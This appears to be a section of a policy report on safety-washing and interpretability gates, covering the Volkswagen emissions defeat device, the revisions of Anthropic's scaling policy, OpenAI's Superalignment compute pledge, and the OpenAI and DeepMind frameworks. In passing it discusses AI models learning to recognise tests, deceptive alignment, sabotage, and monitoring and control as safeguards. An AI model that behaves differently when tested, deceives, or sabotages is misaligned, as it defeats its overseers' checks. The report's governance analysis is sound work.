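The gate also gave manufacturers a reason to build cars that performed well only during the official test. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving the controls were much less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, or up to nine times for those with a larger engine. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

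The people who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and hoped to show European lawmakers that cars built for the stricter American limits did better. Its contract with West Virginia University was worth about $69,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

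The university team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW in California in 2013. They fitted each car with a portable measuring system, which WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes as a scaled-down version of laboratory equipment. They drove the cars through cities, along motorways and up a mountain road, and took the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

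*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the five main routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed easily when the team ran the official test at the state's laboratory. The researchers had also run their portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments on the Passat, so a faulty sensor was unlikely to explain the high road readings.

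Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and limited their conclusions to the three cars. But the gap was large enough that the EPA and California's regulator investigated. Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall in December 2014. In September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, it admitted that the cars contained software to defeat the test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The admission came more than two years after the road tests, and the company had been selling such cars since 2008.

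Volkswagen agreed to a $15.3 billion civil settlement that included buying back or repairing cars. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay another $4.3 billion, ABA Journal's *Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3B in penalties in emissions scandal* reported. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. The two sums come to about $33,000 for each affected car in the US.

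Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had already sued the company in 1974, over devices that defeated the emissions test on 1973 models, and that the company settled for $120,000. A penalty that small could hardly deter a large manufacturer. The later penalty was enormous, but, as in the invented cost example, a penalty deters a company only to the extent that it expects to be caught.

Volkswagen's conduct meets this report's definition of safety-washing because the company presented its cars as cleaner than they were, used the test results to get permission to sell them, and profited from the sales. Its conduct was also deliberate fraud, whereas most of the weak evidence that critics of interpretability gates worry about would not be fraudulent.

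### How far the comparison goes

The lesson about enforcement applies fairly directly to AI. A threat to stop an entire industry is hard to believe once many people depend on that industry, and a regulator with no smaller penalty will probably give way. Ruckelshaus found a useful compromise when he granted more time but required converters in one large market. Similarly, an interpretability gate could allow a delay only if the developer met a lower standard in the meantime, such as explaining one dangerous behaviour in full.

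Fixed tests are also a problem for both cars and AI models. Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise the official test because its driving pattern was public and rarely changed. Carder and colleagues suggested surprise driving cycles, or cycles that regulators change from time to time. AI evaluators need such variety even more, because a model can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to.

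The patent results are a weaker guide to interpretability. Carmakers faced a hard engineering problem in 1970, but they already had promising technology. The U.S. Department of Transportation traced the three-way converter back to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s, and credited its eventual adoption to cheaper components and international competition as well as tighter rules. By 1972, one test car had met the 1975 limits. No AI developer has a comparable prototype, which would be a large model understood well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. The car rules are good evidence that a gate can speed up work on a promising technology, but much weaker evidence that it can produce one that doesn't exist.

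Postponement may also do more harm with AI than with cars. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have only a small effect on total pollution, since older cars made up most of the traffic and the 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones. Smog builds up gradually, and a later rule can still reduce it. But a single postponement at the wrong time could defeat the purpose of a gate meant to stop the release of a model that might cause a catastrophe.

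But the greatest difference is what outsiders can measure. Nitrogen oxide emissions are measured in grams, and two competent teams testing the same car on the same road should get similar results. A university could borrow or buy the cars and test them for less than $70,000, without the manufacturer's help. Outsiders usually cannot examine the internals of a leading AI company's model unless the company gives them access, and there is no standard unit for how well anyone understands it. Volkswagen had to explain why its cars emitted many times the legal limit, but an AI developer accused of exaggerating its understanding could reply that its critics had chosen the wrong measure.

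## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), an attempt to impose on itself the kind of gate Congress had imposed on carmakers. What followed is the closest thing to a test of Hubinger's incentive argument. The company built the safeguards it knew how to build but never wrote the stricter rules that might have required interpretability. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause.

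### The 2023 design

Anthropic wrote the policy as a set of if-then commitments because the dangers it addressed did not exist yet. A model that passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would need the safeguards of the next AI Safety Level (ASL). In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", because the models that would need them were several generations away.

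Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, calls itself a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the commitment sentence.

Anthropic said in 2023 that the threat of a pause would give it an incentive to solve safety problems. It now calls the same mechanism a "forcing function", meaning that staff would take a safeguard more seriously if they could not train or launch a model without it. This is Hubinger's argument applied within one company, with no government to enforce the rule.

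The company also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. It expected to need their help because some later safeguards, such as making models highly resistant to misuse by hostile states, already looked difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. A company that doesn't expect to pass a gate alone has less reason to spend money trying, so the policy was a weaker test of the incentive argument than it first appears.

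The commitment also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would put significant effort into urging the US government to regulate.

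### What Anthropic asked of interpretability

In 2023 Anthropic said that ASL-4 might require methods that were still unsolved research problems, and gave the example of using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. This would have become an interpretability gate if the company had later made it a requirement.

The second version came closer to Hubinger's idea of testing understanding. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, a threshold called AI R&D-4, the company would have to write an "affirmative case". According to the summary on Anthropic's policy page, this document would identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the company had mitigated them. This was a real requirement, but the summary doesn't include a method, so a developer might satisfy it with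 behavioural tests and close monitoring without learning anything about the model's internals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is the most explicit about interpretability and the least binding. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. Interpretability is in the first list, for models that can automate AI research, where Anthropic says it will assess its models' behaviour and tendencies, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". According to a footnote, the list only summarises plans made elsewhere, so the interpretability plan has no more force than the non-binding goal it summarises.

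The recommendations for the whole industry don't mention interpretability. Under them, a developer whose models could sabotage its work should make a strong argument that they won't, probably using some combination of restricted access, capability tests, monitoring and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. For models that can automate research, the standard of proof is higher, but the kinds of evidence are much the same. A developer could in principle meet these recommendations with a control argument, a legitimate alternative to interpretability that a Redwood Research employee described in 2023.

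| Version | What bears on interpretability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Using interpretability to show that an ASL-4 model is unlikely to behave catastrophically | Example of a possible future requirement |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Affirmative case about misaligned goals at AI R&D-4 | Requirement, with no method named in Anthropic's summary |
| 3.4 (July 2026), company plan | Alignment assessments that include interpretability | Non-binding plan |
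| 3.4 (July 2026), industry list | Evidence that models lack a tendency to deceive or sabotage | Recommendation, one kind of evidence among several |

### The safeguards that the policy produced

ASL-3 is the best evidence for the incentive argument. Its rules for releasing a model mainly aim to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has been improving them since. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP, and some companies have since built classifiers to detect content about biological weapons.

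This account comes from Anthropic, which wrote the policy and might have built classifiers anyway to avoid the scandal of its model helping a terrorist. Still, the policy plausibly led to the classifiers, because it named the danger and required the safeguard before release. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, stresses how much effort ASL-3 took, and they don't dispute that Anthropic did the work.

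But the engineers knew roughly what to build. In October 2024, seven months before activation, Anthropic published a plan with four layers: controls on who could use the model, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards. For the monitoring, Anthropic suggested using a small, cheap model to scan everything and a larger one to examine whatever looked suspicious.

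They could also tell whether the safeguards worked, because a tester either gets the model to answer a forbidden question or fails. Anthropic later automated this testing and compared the results with those of outsiders it had paid to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and equalled it once. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders had needed weeks or months. Interpretability has no comparable score. ASL-3, like the catalytic converter, shows that a gate can speed up work when it is already fairly clear how to do it.

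Even here, Anthropic changed the standard before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the security rules so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Until then, the rules had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that a theft by one of a few capable employees would hardly affect this danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, when it was not about to be held to the standard.

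The company has also been fairly open about its failures in judging itself. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for, under which a model should stay well short of a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably.

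### Why ASL-4 stayed unwritten

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, so it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It withdrew this commitment on 31 March 2025, weeks before it activated ASL-3, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that the commitment would add needless complexity.

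The same update added a threshold for models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and divided the existing threshold for AI research into two levels. Hubinger therefore had grounds to reply that the company had specified its ASL-4 thresholds, but the safeguards remained vague. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, and Anthropic conceded this when it used the phrase "largely undefined". Anthropic complied with the wording of its policy by changing it in time, but it did not provide the written standard that some readers might have expected for the next generation of models.

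Anthropic then found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, a problem it calls the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models began passing most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because a model that can answer questions about a pathogen may not be able to help someone grow one. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

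For ASL-3, the company dealt with the uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Caution is harder when the safeguards are expensive or impossible. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued for changing the policy because the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger very costly measures or a pause. The discussion of Hubinger's proposal had mostly concerned weak evidence about safety, but here the same pressure affected the evidence about whether the gate applied at all.

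The AI R&D-4 threshold mattered more for interpretability, because crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write the affirmative case about misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a review of the evidence for the release, supported releasing the model under ASL-3 but warned that Anthropic's process "is breaking down".

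Two weeks later Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed both AI R&D-4 and the duty to write an affirmative case. The timing is consistent with a company trying to avoid a rule that was about to apply. But Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision. Anthropic thus continued much of the analysis but dropped the obligation to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

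### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This had not happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the rule before the rule had ever forced it to pause.

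In the announcement, Anthropic says three causes together made the old policy unworkable: ambiguous tests weakened the public case that models were dangerous, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the last, it cites the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

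Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and writing ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements that it could easily meet. It rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Joe Collman had predicted easy rules. On this point the company did better than he expected, at least in form, because it openly removed the demanding rule instead of pretending to meet a weak one. The practical effect may be much the same for anyone who had counted on the rule to slow the company down.

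In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. One is the risk report, which it promises every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the analysis is good enough. If the argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve it. Anthropic must have an outside expert review a report only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information, though the trust may request a review at other times.

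The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. Anthropic says these are public goals, not "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress toward them.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The new policy still provides for delay, but only in two situations and only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new threshold for automating AI research.

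In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore end the delay by catching up, even if Anthropic had learned nothing more about its model.

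In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions match theirs. If a competitor adopts just one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

If Anthropic and two rivals were all within a few months of automating AI research, and one rival was careless, neither commitment would apply. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and its competitors would not all be safe. A gate would matter most in this kind of race. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to do so, a freedom it already had.

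The threshold has also been hard to define. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the current one, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. The July revision specifies that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach this level of automation as early as 2027.

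### The interpretability goal and its grade

The first Roadmap, from February 2026, included interpretability under a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. By 1 October, the company aimed to assess its models with both interpretability and other methods, with interpretability providing "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test the whole procedure on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. This was a sensible target, close to Sharkey and colleagues' earlier call for the field to outperform simpler techniques.

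Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would achieve the interpretability part of its assessment goal, but highly confident about the other parts. It also warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before release. Because the goal was not a condition of release, the company could release the model and finish the analysis later.

On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It judged that interpretability had become "an important part" of how it examines its models and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. But its assessment did not cover whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, which was the target it had set. For the red-teaming goal, by contrast, Anthropic reported 23 wins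 in 24.

Anthropic counts four of the five goals in its archive as achieved. It retired the fifth, which contained interpretability, without calling it complete. Anthropic (2026) says in the current Roadmap that it needs more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective, and it has not yet set a replacement. Version 3.4 of the policy still lists interpretability among the company's plans for automated research, and Anthropic still says in the Roadmap that it expects to carry out systematic alignment audits. No dated goal currently supports either statement.

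The episode is mild evidence against the idea that public goals can substitute for a gate. Anthropic did use interpretability more, perhaps partly because of the goal, but it could drop the difficult part just by publishing a paragraph on its website. It had said it would try to avoid making goals easier simply because it couldn't meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether it did that here.

### The criticism and the replies

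In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, saw "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases" left to constrain Anthropic. He wrote that the company promises to make a good argument, but "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathized with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but took it as a bad sign that the company could not state any. He thought the parts most likely to matter were the risk reports, the Roadmap and the points at which senior figures could veto a major advance.

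In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the move away from hard commitments, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He expected it to upset some people. But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have gotten the impression that the company was binding itself.

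Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the change was a smaller loss than it seemed. The company could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the overall risk. They thought dropping the promise and explaining why was better than either. They also valued the risk reports, since no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

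Williams and Freund's remaining objections are about enforcement. Pausing sends a strong signal that a company's models are dangerous, whereas admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release anyway will attract much less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, a promise it could keep whatever its rivals did. They add that a company that blames its retreat on a lack of regulation ought to campaign harder for regulation.

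### Was it safety-washing?

The February 2026 decision was not safety-washing as this report defines it, because Anthropic gave up its commitment openly. Anthropic had never built an interpretability gate, so it did not accept weak evidence at one.

The charge of safety-washing is stronger for the earlier years. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic told the public that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed it to do so if a competitor went first. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct it. The policy was less binding than that, and Anthropic benefited from the trust the impression created. It is less clear whether anyone used that impression to justify a particular model. The ASL-3 safeguards were real, and they were the main justification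 for the 2025 releases, rather than the promise to pause.

The fairest description is that Anthropic was honest about abandoning a promise it had let people overestimate. The first of the incentive argument's four premises, that the gate would bind, failed because Anthropic could rewrite the gate it had to obey, and did so before anyone had decided what passing would require.

### Proposals for a shared limit

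Within a year of the rewrite, leading developers were again discussing a gate, this time one that several companies would adopt. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means a better model. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

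This is close to Hubinger's hard gate, except that it allows for monitoring as well as understanding. It also avoids some of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic, because a developer can calculate perplexity from a set of texts without waiting for a laboratory trial.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. He wrote that uncertainty about alignment made it essential to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, without human oversight. But he warned that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it measures only the first stage of training and is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches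 a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought that a simple limit on perplexity would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development. They pointed out that developers could cheat. For example, a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still thought a numerical limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, which is roughly what Anthropic's current policy relies on.

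A perplexity limit would establish when the gate applies, but developers would still have to agree on the milestone for understanding, which Anthropic left unwritten for more than two years. They would have a better reason to write it, because a limit that bound every leading company would remove Anthropic's main argument for giving up its own limit. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one.

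## OpenAI's research pledge and the revised thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy, OpenAI pledged computing power to safety research. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the pledge put no conditions on what OpenAI could train or release. The team meant to use the computing power lasted less than a year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety policies that resemble Anthropic's and have since rewritten them. A California law now penalises large developers for misleading the public about such policies.

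### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge of a new Superalignment team. The team had four years to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution and promised that, over four years, it would devote to the problem 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, as Fortune (2024) reported.

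The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it. To check that system, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internals. OpenAI called the search of the internals automated interpretability. The team would then test its methods on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI reserved no share of the computing power for interpretability.

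Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the new one. Much of what was new was therefore the computing power.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had pledged. Quartz, summarising the same reporting, added that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

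That last figure may not be comparable with the pledge. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its supply kept growing. If the supply had grown tenfold, the entire pledge would have been 2% of the new total. Fortune's report is stronger evidence because its sources said the team never received the promised amount, a claim that doesn't depend on OpenAI's later total. But the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account.

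Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike complained that the company's leaders had given the team too few resources and too little say over its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not dispute this. He thanked Leike and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into its wider research, according to Goldman (2024). Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had left by August.

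The team did produce some interpretability research. Sutskever and Leike helped write a paper that broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features, which OpenAI published in June 2024, after both had left. It is unknown how much more the team would have done with the full 20%.

### Why the pledge did not bind

A pledge of computing power is much easier to check than a standard of understanding, because companies already measure their computing power. Fortune's sources knew that the team was short of processors without needing a theory of interpretability, but two experts with full access to a model could still disagree about whether its developer understood it.

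But OpenAI worded the pledge loosely. It set no schedule, so the company could have spent 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the fourth. It also promised the computing power to the problem and not strictly to the team, so OpenAI could have counted related work elsewhere in the company. When OpenAI dissolved the team, three years of the pledge remained. An outsider would have found it hard to name a date on which the company broke the pledge.

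The pledge also carried no penalty if OpenAI broke it, so each request for GPUs competed with products that earned money. Managers could refuse a request without consequence, at least until people started to resign, whereas under a gate a refusal would have delayed the next model.

Williams and Freund proposed that Anthropic promise minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a promise needs quarterly minimums and an outsider who can see the accounts. Even then, it would guarantee only that the company spent the money, which might go to research that taught little.

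The pledge is better described as a broken promise than as safety-washing. OpenAI gained goodwill from a commitment that it apparently did not fund, but it hardly overstated its understanding, since it admitted in the same announcement that it could not control a superintelligent system. There is also little evidence that it used the pledge to justify a particular release.

### How the two companies rewrote their thresholds

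OpenAI does set conditions on its models in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical risk in four categories. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), tracks three categories. When OpenAI announced a further document on legal compliance, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

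Google DeepMind has published four versions of its equivalent, most recently the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections.

| Document | Main risk categories | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | First version |
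| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Persuasion removed; autonomy and nuclear threats moved to a list for further research |
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Supplements the 2025 version |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | First version |
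| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Misuse; deceptive alignment | Deceptive alignment added |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Misuse, now with harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Manipulation added |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with misalignment and machine-learning research merged | New "tracked" levels in some areas; stronger security |

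In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for reducing them. It dropped persuasion, arguing that the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the old critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, a danger that is hard to regard as minor.

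Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding a level for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI then brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. Criticism had not led OpenAI to restore the category, but legal requirements seem to have done so.

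Google DeepMind said its 2025 revision was meant to match its precautions to the severity of each risk and reserve the strictest for the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025). The same source also describes the levels the company added in 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, judged the latest version an improvement. Its main criticism was that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

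### When a rival's conduct can lower the standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and publicly announce the change. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's.

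These conditions are tighter than those in the footnote that Anthropic used before February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. But if a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could still cut its own substantially and remain more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because the more harm the rival's model could do, the less OpenAI's model would seem to add to the risk.

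Google DeepMind's version is less specific. In 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if most of the industry adopts them.

This point is reasonable for security, because one company's expensive protection achieves much less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a less careful company. It applies less well to interpretability. A developer that understands its model can avoid releasing one that would deceive users, and it gets much of that benefit whatever its rivals do. It would still lose time and customers while it did the research, but those commercial losses don't make the safeguard less effective.

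### What the frameworks ask about a model's internals

Both companies' thresholds concern what a model can do and do not require interpretability evidence. Capability thresholds are usual in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists such thresholds first among the features they share.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses the danger a misaligned model poses when used inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a forum for AI safety researchers, welcomed this as a big improvement on the first version's single sentence about alignment. But it found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate and complained that the framework did not specify how sure the company had to be that any safeguard worked. Without a required level of assurance, OpenAI could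 base a decision to proceed on either interpretability results or a set of behavioural tests.

Google DeepMind's second version addressed deceptive alignment mainly through detection and monitoring, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). The third version looks for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out what would help achieve a goal, at a level where a model might undermine human control. This is also a capability. Google DeepMind calls the approach exploratory, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so the company's interpretability research had no formal power to delay a model.

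ConductAtlas reports that before Google DeepMind broadly releases a model, an internal body must approve a written safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The safety case can include interpretability findings but doesn't have to.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced the results of its tests of Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale. The announcement counts in favour of capability thresholds, because OpenAI reported an unwelcome result about its own product within a day. A model that crosses this threshold needs stronger safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does.

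### California's rule on misleading statements

Companies can revise voluntary policies whenever they like, and until recently a company that misdescribed its policy risked mainly its reputation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added a legal penalty. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify* (2026), because companies design their own precautions and the state can check their claims.

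The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

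DLA Piper (2025) explains that the law makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception would not protect an executive who sincerely believed an absurd claim, though it probably would cover an honest mistake of the kind common in interpretability.

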